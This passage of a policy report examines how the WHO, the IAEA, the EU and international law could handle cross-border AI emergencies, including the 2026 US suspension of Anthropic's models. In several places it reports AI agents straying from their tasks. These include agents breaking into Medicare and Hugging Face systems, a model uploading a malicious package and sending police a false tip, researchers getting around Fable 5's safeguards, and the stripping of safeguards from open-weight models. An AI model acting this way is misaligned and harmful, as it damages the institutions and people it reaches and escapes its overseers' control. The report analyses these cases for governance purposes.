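Governments ended another round in November by reaffirming their aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until the treaty is in force, a country that finds an engineered virus has reason to share the sequence, since others need it to design tests, but has no guarantee of receiving any resulting vaccine.

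#### How reviewers have held the WHO to account

Independent reviews have led to significant changes at the WHO, even though the review panels can't impose any. After the 2014 epidemic, Barbara Stocking's panel found that the organisation had neither the capacity nor the culture to run emergency operations. The WHO's member states then approved the contingency fund that Tedros drew on in May 2026. In 2016 the WHO set up a single emergencies programme and an independent committee to monitor it.

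The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the handling of COVID-19. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. It criticized governments more strongly, many of which did little for weeks after the declaration. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments did not give the WHO either power in the form the panel proposed.

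The Independent Panel returned in August 2026 with *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), which warned that the epidemic could become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history. Unlike most reviews, it appeared before the emergency was over, while there was still time to act on its call for more money and better coordination.

People harmed by WHO staff have received much less from this system. In 2021 an independent commission identified at least 83 alleged perpetrators of sexual abuse during the 2018–20 Ebola response in Congo, 21 of them employed by the WHO. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the WHO had paid $250 each to more than 100 women. The WHO has legal immunity similar to the UN's, so it largely decided for itself what it owed them.

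### The International Atomic Energy Agency

#### Two treaties in five months

On the morning of 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening.

The IAEA's members adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn other states "forthwith" about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The state can send the warning directly or through the IAEA, and must include the time, place and nature of the accident. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

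Under the Convention on Assistance, a state that wants help tells the IAEA or another government what it needs. Governments that are asked must quickly say whether they can provide it, but they don't have to agree. The state that asked directs the work on its own territory.

This second convention also specifies who pays for mistakes, which most coalitions leave open. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state handles claims from people harmed by the foreign helpers, except in cases of wilful misconduct by the helpers. States can opt out of this rule, and several have, but it is still a useful model for AI incidents. If a visiting engineer erased a hospital's records, the hospital would take its claim to its own government, which it can find and may be able to sue.

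#### The emergency centre

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna has officers on call at all times to authenticate warnings, pass them to other governments and arrange assistance. Dozens of states have registered specialists and equipment with the agency's Response and Assistance Network. Staff therefore know in advance who can measure contamination from the air or treat radiation burns, although registration doesn't oblige a state to send anyone.

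The agency rehearses all this in exercises, the largest of which take place every few years and run for a day or more. In June 2025, more than 70 countries practised their response to an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. The exercises test decisions as well as contact details, because governments have to choose what to tell the public and whether to restrict food from the affected area.

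#### What happened at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's emergency centre was in touch with the Japanese authorities that day, but it could pass on little except what Japan had confirmed, and Japan itself knew too little. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo during the first week to ask for better information. Officials rated the accident at level 4 of the seven-level international scale on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 a month after the tsunami.

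Governments also gave conflicting advice. Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States told its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres away. On 30 March the IAEA announced that a soil measurement at Iitate, a village beyond the Japanese zone, exceeded one of its own criteria for evacuation, and it advised Japan to investigate. Japan designated the village for evacuation on 22 April.

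The Japanese government was clearly in charge throughout the Fukushima accident. The IAEA had evidence of a danger to people in Iitate but could only offer advice. Afterwards, member states asked the agency to provide its own analysis in future emergencies, including how an accident might develop. They did not give it the power to order an evacuation, and probably few of them wanted to.

The IAEA is accountable to those same governments through its board and annual conference, so the villagers of Iitate could not have held it responsible for warning too late or too weakly.

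#### An "IAEA for AI" in an emergency

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world might eventually need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI, and António Guterres has supported the idea. Most versions of the idea include inspectors. The IAEA's own inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they have no special powers in an accident. In an emergency, the IAEA's role is to pass on notifications and put states in touch with experts.

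That would still be worth copying. An AI equivalent could receive warnings at any hour and confirm they were genuine. It could also keep a register of engineers who could analyse a runaway agent, and run exercises in which developers had to find logs for a foreign hospital. It would need no inspectors. Chernobyl suggests that governments can agree on the treaties within months after a sufficiently frightening accident.

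The comparison fails in several ways that matter during an emergency. The world's several hundred power reactors are nationally licensed and at known addresses, but an AI agent can run on rented servers in several countries, and an open-weight model can run anywhere. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden and revealed the accident, whereas an agent's logs stay with the company. A reactor's owner usually knows within minutes that something has gone wrong, but OpenAI took 54 days to detect the Medicare breach.

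A notification treaty for AI would therefore have the same weakness as the US-China channel unless it also required states to impose monitoring and reporting duties on their developers.

### The European Union

The EU has more legal power than the WHO or the IAEA but covers only 27 countries. It also spreads that power across several offices, so where a warning goes depends on whether the harm affects computers, affects people's health or comes from an AI model.

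#### From a hospital's engineers to ministers

Suppose an AI agent disables hospital systems in Ireland, Belgium and Poland within a day. The EU's arrangements have three levels.

| Level | Who meets | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | National CSIRTs, through the CSIRTs Network | Compare evidence and share ways to stop the attack |
| Operational | National cyber crisis authorities, through EU-CyCLONe | Assess the consequences and prepare options for ministers |
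| Political | Governments in the Council of the EU | Agree on priorities, public messages and requests for help |

Under EU law, a cyber incident is "large-scale" when it is too disruptive for one member state to handle, or when it significantly affects at least two. The European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network (EU-CyCLONe) connects the officials who manage such crises in each member state. It began in 2020 because engineers could share evidence through computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) but had no regular way to explain it to ministers.

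If the crisis needs political decisions, the government holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response. This brings together ambassadors, ministers and EU institutions to work from a shared account of events. The EU used it during COVID-19, first to share information in January 2020 and then in full from 2 March.

In June 2025 the Council adopted a new cyber blueprint, replacing a 2017 plan. It describes what each body should do before, during and after a crisis, and how an incident moves between levels. It also calls for closer work with NATO and a regular programme of joint exercises. The blueprint is a recommendation, so it creates no new obligation for governments to share information.

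None of these networks can order a member state to disconnect a hospital or accept foreign engineers, so Ireland would run the response to an incident in Ireland. The blueprint clarifies who should talk to whom, but if three governments disagreed about whether to shut down a shared supplier, they would have to persuade one another.

#### The Cybersecurity Reserve

Unlike the networks, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a response team already under contract. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, arranges contracts with private security companies, and member states can request the companies' engineers after a serious incident. Officials must answer a request within 48 hours. The Reserve can also help some neighbouring countries that take part in the EU's digital funding programme.

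In August 2025 the Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run the Reserve for three years, or €12 million a year for the whole EU. That is enough for a few serious incidents but not for an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once. When several requests arrive at the same time, officials have to rank them. The companies' agreements with the governments they help must specify who is liable, which gives victims a better starting point than most coalition missions do.

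The Reserve's engineers, like the foreign teams sent in 2022, would probably arrive too late to contain a fast-moving agent. But they could help restore systems afterwards, when a small country can run out of specialists.

#### Health threats

A national authority that detects a serious cross-border health threat alerts the other national authorities through a dedicated EU system. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assesses the risk, and the Health Security Committee, made up of national officials, coordinates the response. The EU's rules, like the WHO's, cover threats of unknown origin.

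Since 2022 the Commission has been able to recognise a public health emergency at EU level without waiting for the WHO. Recognition allows measures such as monitoring medicine shortages and can speed up the authorisation of medicines. The Council can also activate an emergency framework for buying medical supplies.

These powers date from a failure in February 2020, when Italy asked its EU partners for masks and no member state immediately offered any. France and Germany soon restricted exports of protective equipment. The Commission later bought vaccines for all member states and built up shared stockpiles. National governments still decide on isolation and school closures.

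#### What the Commission can demand of AI developers

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over the developers of general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers of enforcement began on 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code
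- tell a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk
- tell a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is hundreds of times California's maximum. Neither the WHO nor the IAEA has a similar power.

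The powers are designed more for supervision than for emergencies. The Act doesn't require developers to answer within a set number of hours, and the Commission must let a company respond before fining it. A well-advised developer could spend weeks arguing about the scope of a request. A recall also can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The Act's treatment of testing is a more serious gap. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, yet several of the 2026 breaches happened while developers were testing or training their models. If an unreleased model broke into a European hospital, its developer could argue that the model was outside the Commission's authority. The hospital's early warning would go to a CSIRT and the developer's report to the AI Office, and neither law sets a deadline for comparing the two.

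The EU is the most accountable of the three. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The European Parliament can question and dismiss the Commission. Unlike Haiti's cholera victims, who had no such remedy against the UN, people harmed by EU institutions can claim damages in the EU's courts, though they must show a serious breach of the law and rarely succeed.

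Its legitimacy is strong within the EU for the same reasons, but weaker abroad. American officials have repeatedly objected to European rules for American technology companies. Even with a clear legal basis, an order to withdraw a model during a crisis would probably turn into a trade dispute.

### When a government hides the truth

Critics commonly object that standing authorities depend on the governments with the most to hide. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until Sweden detected the radiation. China concealed the extent of SARS in early 2003, and at the start of 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about a new illness. An authority may also flatter a government to keep its cooperation. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that WHO officials had praised China in public while complaining in private that it was withholding data.

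One answer is to gather information without asking the government. The WHO's staff in Congo learned of the 2026 cluster from social media, though they had to seek the government's confirmation before acting on it. Rumours of deaths in a mining town spread fairly easily, but it is harder to see who, other than a whistleblower at the company, would spread one about an AI agent's logs.

Having staff on site is better. IAEA experts have been stationed at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, although Russian forces control it. They have complained of restrictions on where they can go, but they can report explosions and power cuts they witness themselves. An AI authority could similarly station engineers at the largest developers. Such engineers would have seen OpenAI's security alerts in June 2026, though they might not have understood them any sooner than the company did.

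Governments would also conceal less if disclosure did them less harm. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. That probably made other health ministries more reluctant to report outbreaks. In his statement of May 2026, Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness and asked other states not to close their borders. This was sensible, but he could not protect either country if others ignored him.

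For AI incidents, legal powers over the companies are the most promising answer. If a developer sells its model in Europe and the Act applies, the Commission can demand the developer's records without asking the US or Chinese government to vouch for them. The Commission still has to know that there is something to ask for, which Services Australia did not know for 83 days.

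## Acting on an AI model or developer in another country

When an AI agent attacks a country's hospitals, the government can disconnect them and block the internet addresses behind the attack, but the agent keeps running and may return from a different address. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model sold in the EU, and the UN Security Council could in theory order states to cut off an attacker. Most governments can do neither alone, so they depend on companies in other countries to stop the agent.

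### Who controls each containment step

| Step | Who can take it | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account | The developer, or a company that resells access to the model | One user's access | The same person opening another account or using another model |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | The developer and the cloud companies that host the model | All use of the model through those companies | Downloaded copies, or other models with similar abilities |
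| Cut off rented computing | The cloud company | Everything running on those machines | Copies of the agent running elsewhere |
| Hold a DNA synthesis order | The company making the DNA | Delivery of that order | Orders placed with other companies, or DNA made on the customer's own machine |

Closing an account is usually the best first step because it affects hardly anyone else. Withdrawing a model may cut off millions of people, including engineers using it to repair the damage. In several of the 2026 incidents, the developer was running the agent in its own test, so there was no customer account to close and only the developer's staff could stop the run.

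Laboratories often buy the DNA they need from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies compare orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has expected this of its members since 2009, but most countries have no law that requires it. A health ministry investigating an engineered virus could confidentially send companies the sequence and ask them to hold any matching order, which might prevent a second outbreak but would come too late to stop the first.

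A foreign government can ask a company to take one of these steps, order it to do so, or go through the company's home state. Asking is quickest when the company already knows and trusts the officials. Otherwise, its staff have to check that the request is genuine and the accusation is true, since a government could falsely claim that a journalist's account belongs to an attacker.

An order works best when the company has something to lose in the country that issues it. On 30 August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X, which had defied court orders and had no legal representative in Brazil. X eventually complied and paid its fines because it wanted its millions of Brazilian users back, and the service returned on 8 October, 39 days after the block. Kenya would have less leverage than Brazil, and its hospitals couldn't wait that long.

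The company's home state can apply more pressure, as the United States showed in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

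Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction as an export control, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Reuters reported that his stated concern was use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws.

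Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute. Its requests first failed at 9.59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. That night, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

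On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) reports that these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

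#### What the suspension achieved

The suspension probably did very little to contain the risk. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack, and an order to Anthropic could not affect Kimi. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

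Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored low on the first measure. Governments could use such a scale to decide when a restriction is worth the disruption, provided people outside the companies do some of the scoring.

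The order also affected people defending computer systems. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries so they could search for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The order didn't cover that model, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore wider access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

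#### Whether the order was a "kill switch"

Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* agrees that the threat had become real, but cites a precedent in ordinary software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

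Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or other allies, whether it was a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one. He may well be right, but a French hospital that intends to rely on an American model still has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

Lutnick's legal authority was also doubtful. He relied partly on a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, a power that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality.

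The essay's main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user receives answers to questions but never the model's parameters or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a rival can train a copy of the model from a very large number of answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts compiled software, which experts can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

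Other Americans could question the decision in court and through Congress, where users abroad had no representative. A company sued on 23 June, and four members of Congress asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluation and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

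A home state that can cut off a model in under five hours could be very useful to other governments in an emergency. Those governments would need to know how to ask, what evidence to send and who could refuse, and export controls do not set out any of this. Anthropic argued for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process is in Anthropic's interest, but a foreign government asking for help would need it too.

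### What international law allows

#### Territory and consent

A state can make laws about foreign conduct that harms it, but it generally can't enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The American order to Anthropic stayed within this limit because it applied to a company in the United States, even though users around the world lost access.

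If Kenyan police broke into the Finnish server in the earlier example, they would be acting inside Finland. Governments disagree about whether every small intrusion like this is unlawful. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law forbids coercive interference but has no separate rule against breaching sovereignty in cyberspace. Finland and the African Union hold that there is such a rule. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another as unlawful. Kenya is a member, so it would have trouble defending a break-in.

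#### The duty not to let territory be used for harm

In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships and killed sailors in the Corfu Channel. Albania was responsible, whoever had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Under this ruling, a state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

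The duty can cover harm caused by private companies. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State, even though Canada had not told the company to pollute.

When an AI agent causes the harm, whether a state has breached this duty depends partly on when its government knew. No published account suggests that the US government knew about the Medicare break-in when it happened, so it is hard to argue that the United States breached the duty on 19 June. Once Kenya has told Finland about the server, however, Finland can no longer claim that it did not know, and it should take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Canada might have a similar duty concerning the developer.

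Some governments, including the United States, doubt that the duty is legally binding in cyberspace. Those that accept it usually interpret it as requiring an effort rather than a result. A quick, well-documented warning would strengthen Kenya's case under either view.

#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, it must be proportionate, be aimed at the responsible state and not involve force. The injured state must normally demand an end to the breach first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

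These rules are hard to apply to a private developer's agent. The developer's home state is responsible for a break-in by the agent only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the developer's conduct, or later adopted that conduct as its own. Australia therefore had no right to take countermeasures against the United States over the Medicare breach itself.

Kenya could have a case against Finland if Finland knew about the server, could have stopped the attack and refused to. Kenya might then withhold something it owed Finland under a treaty, or argue that disabling the server was itself a countermeasure. Both responses depend on Finland having a binding duty to act. By the time Kenya had shown that Finland refused, the hospitals might have been without their records for days.

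#### Necessity

Necessity suits a stray AI agent better because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. A state can use the plea to excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and didn't seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may have to pay for the damage it causes.

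Lawyers often cite as an example the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, in March 1967. After other attempts to limit the oil spill failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, and no government protested.

Courts have been strict about the plea of necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental danger excused its decision to abandon work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court found the danger too uncertain and not imminent.

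The Medicare breach would fail this test because nobody's life or health depended on the stolen files. The Kenyan hospital case might pass if patients were dying, Finnish officials could not be reached and disconnecting the hospitals would not help. But if the Finnish server also ran a clinic's records, shutting it down could endanger patients there. Necessity is a poor basis for planning a response, although a government might use it as a defence afterwards.

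### Urgent requests between countries

Most governments would do better to get the other state's help. They usually do this through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry asks another's to obtain evidence. Officials check the request, and a court may have to approve it, before the company hands over the data.

| Route | What it can provide | Response time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
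| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence for a criminal case | Typically 6 to 24 months, according to a 2014 assessment | In use |
| Budapest Convention's 24/7 network | A freeze on stored data, and practical help | Contacts at all hours, but no fixed deadline | In use |
| Budapest Convention's emergency protocol | Stored data when someone's life or safety is at risk | Faster handling, but no fixed deadline in hours | Opened for signature in 2022; needs five ratifications |
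| EU production order | Data directly from a service provider | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since August 2026 |
| UN cybercrime convention | A freeze on stored data, and a 24/7 network | None measured | Not in force |

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001, is the most widely accepted binding treaty on cybercrime, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Each member must have a contact on duty at all hours. Members can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while ministries process the full request. Canada, Finland and Argentina have joined, but Kenya could use this network of contacts only if it had joined too.

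Preserving data quickly would be valuable because companies routinely delete logs, but it wouldn't stop an attack or let foreign investigators read the saved data.

The emergency protocol would let authorities get the data itself faster when there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An attack that locks patient records could meet that condition, but the theft of health statistics would not. The protocol needed five ratifications to take effect, and only Serbia and Japan ratified it in its first two years.

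The European production order has the firmest deadline. In most EU countries, a judge or prosecutor can send it to a provider's representative in another EU country without first asking that country's government. It covers communications, hosting and similar services, so how far it applies to AI developers may depend on the service involved.

#### The UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) presents the convention's rapid data preservation and round-the-clock contacts as a response to legal assistance that is often too slow.

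The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it but only three of the required 40 had ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Of the four countries in the Kenyan example, the database lists only Canada as a signatory. The United States has not signed.

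Governments are still arguing over how the UN Cybercrime Convention will work. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), they failed to agree in January 2026 on rules for the conference that will oversee it, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups. They are due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp fears that Russia will use the protocol to promote state control of information.

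#### When nobody intended a crime

Even a treaty with fast procedures could be of little use against an AI agent that strays from its task, because the procedures were designed for criminal investigations. Both conventions define illegal access as an intentional act. Azerbaijan has gone further with a reservation to the UN convention, under which people are criminally liable for illegal access only if they breach security measures to obtain data or have some other dishonest or criminal intent. OpenAI's staff gave the Medicare agent a research task and apparently had no such intent.

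Police could still investigate whether anyone had committed a crime, but if they found no grounds for an investigation, they might have no basis for requesting the logs. The procedures also usually treat the company as a witness with information about a customer, whereas OpenAI was running the agent itself. Governments therefore need a way for regulators or technical teams to request logs and a shutdown without alleging a crime.

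### Open-weight models

None of these requests can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it on new data, and sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms give developers little control over how people use the model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

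Responders can still make the model harder to use for harm. Websites that host it can remove it, which slows new downloads. The largest models need expensive computers that many attackers would have to rent, so cloud companies may be able to block those attackers. Engineers can fix the software flaws that attackers use the model to exploit, and DNA companies can hold suspicious orders whatever model the customer used. These measures deal with particular attackers and weaknesses, so responders may have to repeat them for months.

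Opponents of open release argue that it permanently removes the most direct way to contain a dangerous model. If testers discover after publication that a model gives expert help with pathogens, its developer can correct the next version but not the copies already in circulation. No widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety because nobody was systematically tracking the danger.

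Supporters of openly published models can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it when a foreign government cuts off access to commercial models. Özcan and colleagues cite growing participation in AI projects from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which GitHub, a software platform, attributes partly to open tools. Independent researchers can study a published model after an incident without waiting for its developer's permission.

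Open models help defenders, but that doesn't make every release worthwhile. Many defensive jobs, such as reading logs or checking code for common mistakes, may not need a model that could also help someone build a pathogen. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues propose that openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer could first offer such a model only through its own service, so that outside experts could test it while the company was still able to withdraw it. During that period, foreign defenders would again depend on the developer and its home government for access.

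## Investigating an incident and naming who caused it

Investigators of an AI-enabled incident have to establish what happened, whether AI contributed materially, and who is responsible. They need different evidence for each question, and the people who hold it are often in different countries.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Network logs and damaged machines; patients' samples, the pathogen's genome, and the dates and places of infection | Victims, hospitals and the affected state |
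| Did AI contribute materially? | Records of what the model was asked and what it did; a comparison with what the person could have done alone | The developer, or the user if an open-weight model ran on a private machine |
| Who is responsible? | Account and payment details, seized devices, intercepted messages, and the instructions staff gave an agent | The developer, police and intelligence agencies |

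After the Hugging Face break-in, the company itself worked out much of what had happened. Its engineers rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But they had to wait for OpenAI before they knew whose agents had attacked them, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported.

It is hard to judge whether an AI system contributed "materially" to an incident. If a chatbot gives a poisoner information found in standard textbooks, it has made little difference. Investigators would have to compare the conversation with what the suspect already knew or could easily have looked up. They might also put the same questions to the same version of the model, but only if the developer has kept that version and lets them use it.

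Outsiders can sometimes identify an AI agent's work from public traces. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reports that a member of an online group that tracks AI agents correctly identified the malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models had uploaded. Transluce, a research laboratory, found a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website but linked it only tentatively to OpenAI's agents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI's own records would be the obvious way to confirm or disprove the link.

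### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN investigates alleged chemical or biological attacks through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In 1987, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to carry out these investigations, and the Security Council endorsed this in 1988. Any member state can report an alleged attack. The Secretary-General then decides whether to investigate, and nobody can veto the decision.

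The Mechanism relies on a roster of several hundred experts and dozens of laboratories that governments have nominated, since it has no inspectors of its own. The Secretary-General picks a team from the roster to collect samples, examine patients and interview witnesses. The team needs the consent of any state it enters. It reports whether someone used a chemical or biological weapon but does not assign blame.

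Syria's government requested an investigation on 20 March 2013, a day after an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed at once, but Britain and France wanted him to examine other alleged attacks as well, and he spent months negotiating with Syria over where the investigators could go. The investigators reached Damascus on 18 August, 151 days after the request.

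Three days later, a much larger attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of the city. The inspectors got there on 26 August, although a sniper fired on their convoy, and Ban published their report on 16 September. They had found clear and convincing evidence that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had been used. They did not name who had fired the rockets, but they recorded the direction some had come from, and outside analysts used this to argue that government forces were responsible.

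The team investigated quickly once it reached Damascus, but getting there took almost five months. A similar delay after a biological attack could ruin the investigation, because patients recover or die, hospitals throw away samples, and a pathogen that passes from person to person spreads away from where the outbreak began.

The Mechanism is also less prepared for biological attacks than for chemical ones. Most of the inspectors in Syria came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons. No such organisation exists for biological weapons, and the Mechanism has never investigated an alleged biological attack. Its biologists have other jobs and would have to leave them at short notice. They get some practice. Germany hosted a full field exercise in Berlin in 2022, and several European governments have paid for training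 and for tests of how reliably different laboratories identify the same sample.

An AI-enabled attack would expose two further gaps. The Mechanism covers attacks that may violate the 1925 Geneva Protocol or customary international law, and these rules are better suited to armies than to an individual working in a home laboratory. Also, permission to enter the affected state does not give a team the right to see an AI developer's records in another country.

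### Naming the perpetrators in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint OPCW-UN inquiry that could name those responsible. A separate OPCW mission first established whether a chemical attack had taken place. The joint inquiry then tried to identify the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored it.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for an attack with sulfur mustard. In October 2017 it also concluded that the government was responsible for releasing the sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched ingredients from Syria's own stockpile, which the OPCW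 had sampled after Syria gave it up. Investigators of an AI incident would want a similar sample for comparison, such as a preserved copy of the suspected model whose behaviour they could compare with the attacker's.

Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase that the attacking aircraft had allegedly used. The objection about the town had some force, because the investigators had judged it too dangerous to visit and relied on samples and witnesses that other people had brought out. But Russia used its veto to end the inquiry. It blocked an extension of the mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the finding on Khan Shaykhun, and two more proposals in November, when the mandate expired.

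In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one in Douma in April 2018. The members could act without the Security Council because a treaty organisation already existed and they could make its decisions by a two-thirds majority.

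### Accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention

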